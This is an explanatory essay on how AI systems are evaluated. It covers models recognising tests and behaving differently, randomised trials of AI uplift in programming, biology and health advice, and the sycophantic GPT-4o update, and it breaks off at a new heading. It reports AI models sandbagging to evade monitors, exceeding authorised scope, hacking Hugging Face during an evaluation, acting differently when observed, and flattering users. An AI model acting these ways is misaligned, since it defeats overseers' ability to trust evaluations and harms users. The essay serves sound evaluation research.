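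These results all point towards better behaviour under observation. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) describes an OpenAI study of whether models respect warnings, which found the opposite. All six models did 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points worse in the test than in real coding work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being in an evaluation in 57.0–83.7% of test cases and 4.6–23.5% of real ones.

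This seems to be because many of the models guessed wrongly what the test was for. Those that correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. Those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions succeeded only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because they took the warning itself for an attack. Harder cases might have caused both the wrong guesses and the failures, so Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the right or the wrong objective moved its results substantially in opposite directions. They caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately, and that they studied only six models.

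### Why good results lose more than bad ones

Consider again the developer with 30,000 clean conversations, and suppose the worst about its assistant. It recognises a share *d* of test conversations and never deceives anyone in those. In the others, and in real use, it deceives people at a rate *q*. The chance that a test conversation reveals deception is then *q*(1 − *d*), so the rule of three gives an upper bound of

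*q* ≈ 3 / (*n*(1 − *d*)).

| Share of tests recognised | Clean conversations that still count | 95% upper bound on deception in use |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 90% | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 99% | 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 100% | 0 | None |

Test results would lose less of their value as evidence if the model changed its behaviour less when it recognised a test. But the developer does not know *d*, and counting the times the model mentions a test gives at best a rough minimum for it.

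Bad behaviour in a test is stronger evidence than good behaviour. If observation restrains a model at all, a model that deceives testers while knowing that they are watching will probably deceive customers at least as often. A comparison of two models by OpenAI shows both kinds of result. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authorised scope. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%.

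The 48% is good evidence of a fault in Sol. The 0% would fit a model that has learned to respect limits, but also one that recognised what was being tested. Six days after release, OpenAI amended Astra's system card to say that observing no failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should weigh this result together with the findings on evaluation awareness. Passing a test that the model recognises still supports the claim that it can stay within its limits, at least when it knows someone is checking.

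A low score on a test of dangerous skills is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than a high score, because a model can do badly on purpose but can't fake a working solution to a hard problem. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model was able to underperform without being detected.

### When the model takes the test for a game

A failure on a recognised test is weaker evidence if the model misbehaved because it thought nothing was at stake. It may have taken a request for harmful instructions as an exam question, or a scene with a corrupt employer as a story in which it was supposed to play the villain. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) finds that the kind of test a model believes it is facing predicts its compliance better than its overall awareness of being tested, and recommends that evaluators report these beliefs separately.

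*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) argues that some misbehaviour is a performance for researchers who seem to want it. One piece of evidence is a steering experiment on the model GPT-OSS-20b, in which strengthening its tendency to please people raised its evaluation awareness about as much as strengthening features linked to scheming, the covert pursuit of its own goals. This links eagerness to please with noticing tests, but a model that notices a test for either reason could still be misbehaving genuinely rather than performing.

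A developer cannot dismiss a failure just by saying that the model thought its actions had no real consequences. Models also mistake real work for tests, as they did in up to 23.5% of the cases from real coding work, and a model that is less cautious when it thinks nothing is real may be less cautious then too. Actions during a test can also affect real companies, as in the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an evaluation. To discount a failure, the developer needs evidence that the model would assume such a situation had no real consequences only when that was true.

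### Realistic tests, internal measurements and real traffic

Testers can try to make tests harder to recognise. Replaying recorded conversations brings models' awareness of being tested close to its level in real use, but the most dangerous situations hardly ever occur in the recordings, so testers have to invent them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates two things that could reveal a test, the task and the environment in which the model does it. To measure how well models could tell tests from real use, the institute collected records of its own staff using a coding agent, then ran real and invented tasks in both a public testing tool and its own improved environment.

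Gains in realism may not last. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Telling a model that it is deployed is also not enough to stop it from treating a prompt as a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that produces a marker when it takes a prompt for an evaluation. Telling the model that it was not in an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker, but telling it that it was deployed had a much weaker effect. A deployed model can still be evaluated, so the second statement does not rule out a test.

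Internal measurements might detect that a model has recognised a test even when it does not say so. They are hard to check because nobody has an independent record of what a model has recognised but not stated. Anthropic's steering of Opus 4.6 reduced what the model said about tests without much affecting its unstated awareness. A developer can still run each test with and without steering to suppress test awareness and publish both results. A large difference is a reason to doubt the results, but because test awareness overlaps with refusal, neither figure is a forecast of behaviour in deployment.

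Comparing test cases with similar cases in real traffic can reveal a gap in behaviour without establishing whether the model recognised the test. Hsu and Arnesen say OpenAI is starting to track this gap. Their own result is the best argument for doing so, because anyone who assumed that models behave better in tests would have corrected the scores in the wrong direction. Like all monitoring, though, this comparison comes too late to protect the first users and can miss rare behaviour.

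### Inspected people and firms

AI systems are not the only subjects that may behave differently when tested. People do so when they know researchers are studying them, which is why drug trials often don't tell patients which treatment they received. Firms also tidy up before an inspection, but people still consider inspections useful.

The best-known case is Volkswagen, which from 2009 sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official laboratory emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only then. The laboratory measurements were accurate, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by fitting portable instruments to diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. They published their findings in 2014, regulators investigated, and Volkswagen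 admitted the deception in September 2015. The European Union later added road tests to its approval procedure.

The reply is right that inspectors can succeed even if a system recognises a test, provided they can also measure what happens in use. AI testers have some advantages over emissions inspectors, because they can copy a model, give each copy a version of the same case with one detail changed, and look at the model's internal activity. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software deliberately, so there were documents to find and people to prosecute, and the prosecutions gave other carmakers a reason not to try the same thing. A language model may learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

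Outsiders also find it harder to check AI in use than to check cars. The West Virginia researchers could borrow or rent cars and test them with their own instruments, but the logs of an AI assistant belong to the company that runs it. The Volkswagens polluted heavily on ordinary drives, so testing two of them was enough to reveal the problem. An inspector would need tens of thousands of real conversations to catch an assistant that deceives 1 user in 10,000.

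## What can a live trial establish?

Logs of real conversations can show that an assistant misled a patient about her medicine, but not whether she would have been better informed without the assistant. Investigators can estimate the assistant's effect by running a live trial with a comparison group.

### The outcome nobody sees

Statisticians describe the problem in terms of potential outcomes. Let Y be 1 if a patient takes her medicine correctly and 0 if she does not. Y(1) is her outcome if she gets the assistant, and Y(0) is her outcome if she doesn't. The assistant's effect on her is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can observe, because she cannot both have the assistant and go without it. Investigators can, however, estimate the average effect over a group:

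average effect = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)],

where E stands for the average over everyone in the group.

A hospital might estimate how much an AI assistant helps patients take their medicine correctly by comparing patients who chose to use it with those who didn't. Suppose the assistant makes no difference, but careful patients are more likely to use it. If 80% of users and 60% of non-users take their medicine correctly, the hospital will see a difference of 20 percentage points that the assistant did not cause. If a coin toss decides who gets the assistant instead, the two groups will have roughly equal numbers of careful patients, and will also be roughly balanced on characteristics that nobody recorded. The difference between the groups' results then estimates the assistant's average effect. Chance can still make the groups unequal, and the confidence interval around the estimate allows for that.

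An offline test measures the assistant's answers, but Y describes what a patient does after reading them, so the test provides neither of the two averages. The patient may misread a correct answer or fail to mention an important symptom. Even a test that predicted E[Y(1)] exactly would leave E[Y(0)] unknown.

An assistant's effect can also vary between patients in ways the average doesn't show. The average effect could be zero, for example, if the assistant helped half the patients and harmed the other half equally.

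### How many people a trial needs

Suppose 5% of amateurs can break into a practice computer network without AI, and a regulator wants to know whether an assistant raises that share to 15%. The trial's power is its chance of detecting such a rise if the rise is real. By convention, investigators usually aim for 80% power and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. The number of people they need in each group is then about

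*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²,

where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the two success rates, 1.96 reflects the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 the 80% power. With rates of 5% and 15%, this comes to about 140 people per group. Smaller differences and rarer outcomes need far more.

| Change to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| From 5% to 15% | 140 |
| From 5% to 10% | 430 |
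| From 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |

The last row shows why a live trial is usually impractical for testing a claim about rare deception. A trial can, however, establish whether a system has a large effect on a common outcome.

Small trials are especially misleading when a developer wants to report that its system gives no dangerous help. If the assistant tripled the success rate from 5% to 15%, a trial with 30 people in each group would have only about a one in four chance of detecting the rise, so the most likely result would be "no significant difference".

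*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations, proposes a false-alarm rate of 0.5% for new claims about what AI causes, on the grounds that false positives set bad precedents in a young field. This would raise the required sample from 140 people per group to about 230.

### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

The 19% slowdown among experienced programmers comes from a trial by METR, an independent research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report the trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, which took about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with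 and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided for nearly every task whether they could use AI.

The team fixed the tasks before the toss because AI can inflate other measures of output. Developers may write longer code that does the same thing, or split one piece of work into several. The quantity of interest was the percentage change in completion time:

*S* = E[time with AI allowed] / E[time with AI disallowed] − 1.

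| Source | Change in completion time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by forecasts made before random assignment. Correcting for this reduced the difference to 19%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%, so the result would not meet the stricter 0.5% significance threshold.

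Screen recordings showed that, with AI allowed, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' deep knowledge of their projects and the size of those projects, which averaged over a million lines of code. These explanations are speculative, because the coin toss did not assign developers to familiar or unfamiliar projects.

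*Principles and Guidelines* suggests wording a well-scoped claim so that it names the people and tasks, the kind of access to AI, the effect and its uncertainty, the comparator and the period. The trial supports a claim of this form, that for 16 experienced developers doing short tasks on large projects they knew well, permission to use the AI tools of February to June 2025 lengthened the work by about 19%, compared with no generative AI. It does not show that AI slows programmers down in general. Becker and colleagues say that AI might well speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better systems might speed up even these developers.

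The trial is better evidence about self-reports. A company that surveyed these developers afterwards would have got even the direction of the effect wrong.

### When nobody will go without

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) judged the trial's data an unreliable signal of how AI was affecting productivity. The main reason was that more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI.

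METR (2026) reports that 30% to 50% of the developers who did take part left out some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, eight would take nine hours each and two would take one hour each, which cuts the total time by 26%. If the developer withholds the two tasks where AI helps most, the trial will show a saving of only 10%, even if the remaining tasks are assigned at random to be done with or without AI.

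The raw results pointed towards a speedup. The ten returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took an estimated 4% less (interval 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks these figures probably understate the true effect, but calls them only very weak evidence of its size. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have discouraged people from taking part. Some developers ran AI agents on one task while working on another, which made it hard to measure the time spent on each.

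This problem is likely to recur wherever people adopt AI enthusiastically. Early on, researchers can easily find people willing to work without the system, but those who get it have had little practice with it. Once users are practised, the people who would lose most by giving up the system refuse to do so, which leaves the trial with those to whom the system matters least. A fair comparison with no AI may therefore be possible only for a short time.

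METR considered several ways to address this problem. More people might comply if the experiments were shorter and better paid. Assigning each developer to work either with or without AI throughout would stop them from choosing tasks to suit the random assignment of each task, but would make recruitment even harder.

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot from November 2026 in which METR used a different comparator, an older model. METR randomly assigned people to work with Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours to make the same program for fine-tuning a model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

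Participants did not have to give up AI and could not withhold the task. But the result, which METR published as an unpolished research note, covers one task and describes only the difference between two models. It would help a buyer deciding whether to upgrade. A regulator who wants to know how much AI adds in total would need a connected series of such comparisons going back to no AI, with similar people and work in each.

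Without a comparator, investigators often go back to asking people for their own estimates. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. Their median estimates were that AI had made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question's wording. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard that isn't very important and would once have taken days. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group.

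The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees with access to the company's most capable internal model told METR they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. It also reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. The two figures measure different things, but the first relies on employees' impressions of how productive they would have been without AI, and impressions of this kind misled the developers in 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can do little to check METR's overall assessment.

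### A/B tests and the model that flattered

Companies with many users can run randomised trials cheaply. In an A/B test, a company gives a new version of its product to a random share of users and leaves the others with the old version, so nobody has to go without the product. It then compares figures that it already collects, such as how often people approve of an answer or return the next day. With millions of users, the company can detect very small differences.

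On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Before the release, the offline tests looked good and users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Users soon found that the updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered them and endorsed what they said, including bad ideas and angry impulses. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

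The trial may have been properly randomised, and if users who got the new version rated it more highly, the update probably caused the difference. The mistake was to treat approval as a measure of how well the model served people. Flattery raises approval, so sycophancy improved the model's results in a test that should have exposed it. OpenAI later said that the update had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users in training, which may have weakened the restraints on sycophancy. The company was therefore checking the model with much the same kind of evidence it had used to train it.

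Offline tests and the live trial both missed the fault, so the case does not show that either method is better. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. A live trial might have exposed it by measuring whether people later regretted acting on the model's advice. The only warning came from testers, but their doubts were vague and unquantified, and OpenAI gave more weight to the figures from the tests and trial.

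### Outcomes that are easy to count

Researchers running programming trials must also choose which outcome to measure. Exame's *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (2026), a Brazilian press report, describes three randomised trials at companies, with 4,867 developers in all. Those given an assistant that suggested code completed 26% more tasks, and the less experienced developers gained more. Exame notes that the number of completed tasks does not measure the code's quality or security, or how much work it caused later.

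This result doesn't contradict the slowdown METR found, because the two studies involved different people and tools and measured different outcomes. But a manager who read only one of them could easily form the wrong expectation.

Work that is easy to count may also fail to produce what the company wants. Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) uses 300 million work events from 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because the firms chose when to adopt. Coding productivity rose, but software output did not rise in proportion. With AI agents, the obstacle was code review, where colleagues check changes before accepting them. Reviews took longer, and more changes needed revision. A trial that counted only lines of code would have measured the gain in coding but not the delays in review.

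### Spillovers, updates and short trials

The notation Y(1) and Y(0) assumes that each person's outcome depends only on whether that person gets the system. In practice, one person's use often affects other people's outcomes.

The difference between the groups in a live trial shrinks when people in the control group use AI on their own. Suppose an assistant raises the success rate by 10 percentage points among people who use it. If 90% of the treatment group and 30% of the control group use such an assistant, the groups will differ by only about 6 points. Detecting a difference of 6 points rather than 10 with the same power would require nearly three times as many people.

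Spillovers can also make a system look better than it is. If half of a company's programmers get an agent and swamp the reviewers with new code, the other half will wait longer for reviews too. The trial will then compare the first group with colleagues whom the agent has slowed down, so it will not measure the harm to the company as a whole.

A common remedy is a cluster trial, which assigns whole teams, classes or hospitals instead of individuals. This keeps most of the spillover within each cluster, but people in the same cluster resemble one another, so each additional person adds less information. With clusters of 20 people and a correlation of 0.05 within clusters, the correction used for similar test prompts raises the required sample from 140 people per group to about 270.

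AI systems also change while a trial is running. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about such trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* summarises the difficulties they described: models develop quickly, people's usual ways of working shift, some participants are much better at using AI than others, and it is hard to control who uses what in real workplaces. The solutions Paskov and colleagues document include test systems that track versions and shared libraries of standard tasks.

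Investigators can also freeze the model for the length of the trial, as the guidelines recommend. They then know exactly which version they tested, but the company may have replaced it by the time they publish. If they allow updates during the trial, they estimate an average effect across several versions, which may not be the effect of any one of them.

A longer trial makes this problem worse, but a short one can miss effects that take time to appear. People may get better at using a system, lose skills they no longer practise, or stop checking its answers once it has been right for a month. In METR's first trial, developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with the main AI tool, which is little evidence of what a year of use would do. A week-long A/B test can't show whether people who enjoy an assistant's company in the first few days are lonelier by the end of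 the year.

The guidelines are new, and nobody has yet tested whether following them leads to better research, as noted in their text. Small teams may struggle to meet all 33.

### Estimating the effect of a model that was never in the trial

If a new trial after every update is too slow, investigators may still learn something from the old one. In *Just Trial Once*, Chen and Oberst (2025) show how to use data from a cluster trial to bound the effect of a later model.

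One of their examples is a tool that watches patients' vital signs and alerts clinicians to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some hospitals in the trial get the tool and others get none. The developer then produces a new version. For each type of patient, the investigators ask whether any hospital in the trial received the same output that the new version would give:

- If the new version would stay silent, they use results from patients for whom no alert was raised, including those in hospitals without the tool.
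- If it would raise an alert, and an equally accurate tool in the trial did so too, they use the results from that tool.
- If only a less accurate tool raised the alert, its results set a lower limit. If only a more accurate one did, its results set an upper limit.
- If nobody in the trial received that output for such patients, their survival could be anything from 0% to 100%.

A new version that alerts less often than the old one is fairly easy to assess, but one that alerts for new kinds of patients is harder because nobody has seen how clinicians respond to those alerts.

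Chen and Oberst illustrate this with a simulation of four equally large groups of patients, whose risk of disease ranges from 90% in group A to 50% in group D. Clinicians already watch group A closely, so an alert adds little there, but it greatly improves survival in the other three. The table shows the results calculated from their chosen survival rates, without sampling error.

| Tool | Alerts for | Accuracy | True survival | What the trial data show |
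|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | – | 30% | 30% |
| First trialled tool | B | 42.5% | 44% | 44% |
| Second trialled tool | C, D | 37.5% | 57% | 57% |
| First new tool | B, C, D | 47.5% | 71% | 70–83% |
| Second new tool | A, B | 62.5% | 48% | 36–63% |

The second new tool is the most accurate, so a developer that relied on an offline test would choose it. But it would save far fewer patients than the first new tool, because many of its correct alerts give clinicians information they already have. The trial data show that the first new tool is better than anything in the trial, although no hospital has used it. They do not show whether the second is too, because no tool in the trial raised an alert for group A.

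These limits hold only under several assumptions. The tool must affect patients only through its outputs and its overall accuracy, which influences how much clinicians trust it. For a given output, greater accuracy must never make patients worse off. When the tool raises no alert, clinicians must act as they would without it. This last assumption could easily fail if clinicians come to rely on alerts and watch patients less closely without them.

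Trial data can show that some assumptions are false. If patients for whom the tool gave no alert did worse than similar patients in hospitals without it, then getting no alert was not equivalent to having no tool. With two or more tools in the trial, investigators can also check whether patients did worse under the more accurate one when both gave the same output. Chen and Oberst therefore recommend trials that include several models. Even if the assumptions pass these checks, they may not hold for the next model.

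The method suits tools with a few possible outputs, and so far its inventors have demonstrated it only in simulation. A chat assistant writes a different answer almost every time, so hardly any patient in the old trial would have received the same output, and the limits would be too wide to be useful. Investigators could sort the answers into types, such as "see a doctor today" and "wait a week", but they would have to assume that the wording within each type doesn't affect what patients do.

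## Do offline tests and live trials agree?

Live trials take so long to organise that developers and regulators usually have to judge a system from offline tests alone. Researchers can find out how risky this is by using both methods to study much the same question. They have done this for laboratory biology, health advice, programming and running a shop, though the questions matched more closely in some cases than in others. Only the biology and health studies randomly assigned people to work with or without AI.

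### Virology questions and laboratory work

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about laboratory experiments, many of them about troubleshooting. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, developed it, and its results have influenced AI companies' decisions to add safeguards. According to METR, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists in early 2025 on questions from their own specialties. But the experts' average score was only 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, so o3 could outperform most of them without being reliable.

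*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a newer model, describes the test as measuring risk-relevant knowledge rather than the ability to misuse biology from start to finish. Active Site, another non-profit, ran a randomised trial to see whether such knowledge helps beginners in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Of these, 76 could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory during the summer of 2025, with goals but no instructions. The three core tasks were to keep human cells growing,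 to assemble pieces of DNA, and to produce a virus that cannot replicate on its own. Together these stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The scientists who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
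| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with AI and five without it completed all the core tasks.

This result surprised most of the people who had tried to predict it. Before anyone knew the result, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict it (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

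| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Median of everyone asked | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The forecasters clearly expected too much of novices who had AI. If 27% of them could complete the core tasks, the chance of four or fewer out of 77 succeeding would be about one in a million. Even if the true figure were 16%, the chance would be only about 0.4%.

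The trial is much less informative about how much AI helped. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the doubling that most forecasters expected. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The virologists made the least accurate forecasts for both groups, but they expected the smallest relative benefit and may turn out to have been closest on that.

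Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so its result is more tentative than the main one. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed, and did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A modest benefit therefore looks probable and a very large one unlikely, but the data are also consistent with no benefit or a slight harm.

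### Why the novices gained so little

Models lose some of their advantage when novices use them, even when the novices only have to answer questions. Hindustan Times reports that novices using AI scored 28% on the virology test, while recent models working alone scored 55% to 61%. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, also found that models alone often did better than the novices using them.

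Across eight sets of computer-based tasks, the novices with AI in that study were still 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This ratio is a fairer comparison with the laboratory trial than the 94% figure, because both studies measured people with AI against people without it. The two studies' intervals do not quite overlap. AI seems to have helped people less with laboratory work than with computer-based tasks, although a ratio of correct answers is not strictly comparable with a ratio of finished laboratory tasks.

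There is evidence both for and against the obvious explanation, that text cannot teach manual skill. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn what healthy cells look like by seeing them than by reading about them. But experts had expected growing cells to be the task that depended most on manual skill, and more than half of the novices managed it even without AI. AI also seems to have helped most with this task, since people with AI succeeded about six days sooner.

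AI gave no such advantage in assembling DNA, which begins with a choice that people make on a computer. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. In the AI group, 60 people had requested materials for this task, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen the right pieces of DNA. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method in their final attempt. Twelve people succeeded, which is 41% of the 29 but 21% of the 56. The lower figure had made clumsy laboratory work look like the main obstacle.

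That 41% may overstate the novices' ability, since those who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. It still changes the explanation. The models often gave wrong advice on a problem that requires no manual skill, and the novices did not notice. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions in most biology benchmarks, using the correct terms and supplying the relevant details. A beginner may do neither. An offline test built from beginners' own messages might have revealed the fault without a laboratory.

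*ABC-Bench* (2026) gives some idea of what happens when a robot replaces the beginner. o4-mini, one of the models available to participants in the trial, wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA successfully. This shows that a model of that generation could write instructions that worked in at least one real laboratory, but the task differed from the one in the trial, so the result doesn't prove that communication was the problem there.

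### Could the trial have understated the danger?

A trial's result depends on both what the model can do and how well the participants use it. In a post for METR, one of the people who ran the biology trial warns that it may therefore understate what models could do in the real world. Many people are slow to learn how to use AI well, and other companies may take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. For example, 40% of the trial's AI group never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of a failed experiment might help a model diagnose it.

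Participants who exchanged more text with the models, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so there is little sign that more use would have helped them. But participants chose how much to use AI, and people may use it more when they are struggling, so this is weak evidence about what better training would achieve. The time limit is a stronger reason for caution. Participants could not study at home, and anyone still on a late step after eight weeks counted as a failure, even if two more weeks would have been enough.

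The trial also made the work artificially easy. Active Site provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not require anyone to connect the steps into a complete project. This helped both groups, and it is hard to say whether AI would make more or less difference to someone who had to arrange everything alone. So the result is neither an upper nor a lower limit on how much AI could help a determined person.

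Time was a bigger obstacle to earlier evidence than money. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year, and AI companies released four leading models while it was running. The METR post therefore proposes holding such trials on a regular schedule instead of before every release. It puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million, compared with about $0.4 million for the virology test and $2.9 million for another biology benchmark, LAB-Bench.

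### Health advice

In the biology trial, the test and the task were quite different. A trial led by the University of Oxford allows a closer comparison, because models and people faced the same cases. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), three doctors wrote ten short scenarios in which someone at home feels ill, and four other doctors listed the conditions that might be responsible. The researchers asked 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine themselves in one or two scenarios, name the possible conditions, and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

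When the models received the full scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time, but people using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as those of the people using the models (interval 1.45 to 2.13). The models alone were right about what to do next 56.3% of the time. Their users were right less than 44.2% of the time, which did not differ significantly from the control group's result.

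In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations with participants, depending on the model. The researchers read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out information the model needed, and the person supplied more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models could also be inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

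The larger loss came afterwards, when people had to decide which of the models' suggestions to believe. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. The participants' final lists were 39% correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions.

Part of the gap comes from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it named any relevant condition, so longer lists had an advantage, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The choice of what to do allows a fairer comparison because everyone gave exactly one answer. On that question, the gap was about 12 percentage points instead of 60. That choice also matters more to patients, because those who go to hospital in time can get the right treatment without having guessed the diagnosis.

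The trial is also limited because its scenarios were imaginary. Someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully than someone reading about it, or might be too frightened to describe it well. The trial doesn't show what happens to people's health either.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether offline tests could have predicted their results, and found that neither of the two they tried reliably identified which cases would cause trouble. The first used 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores on these questions were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the models. In several cases the benchmark score was above 80% while the users' score was below 20%. The second test replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients did better than the human participants,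 and the two groups' results were only weakly correlated.

Medical training may not solve the problem. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with AI were only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without it, and both groups did worse than the AI alone.

### Would newer models do better?

The three models in the Oxford trial date from 2024, and their successors may be better at asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between what a patient first says and the tidy case in a benchmark. Doctors close this gap by taking a history. In an older study cited in the paper, doctors' diagnoses based on a referral letter and a conversation matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients. A model that asked the right questions could make up for much of what people leave out, but it would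 still have to persuade them to act on the answer.

Tests of newer models have not yet settled whether offline tests and live trials agree. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) examined how well models judge the urgency of a medical problem. Its main comparison covered five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They were right 63.6% of the time with an exam-style prompt, and 70.1% of the time with messages worded like a patient's and no restriction on the form of the answer. In this case, the exam-style test would have understated how well the models could do under more realistic conditions.

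But researchers wrote those messages, and nobody had to understand the replies or act on them. The study covers only the model's side of the conversation, while the largest loss in the Oxford trial was on the user's side. Nobody appears to have published a replication of that trial with newer models and members of the public.

### Code that passes its tests

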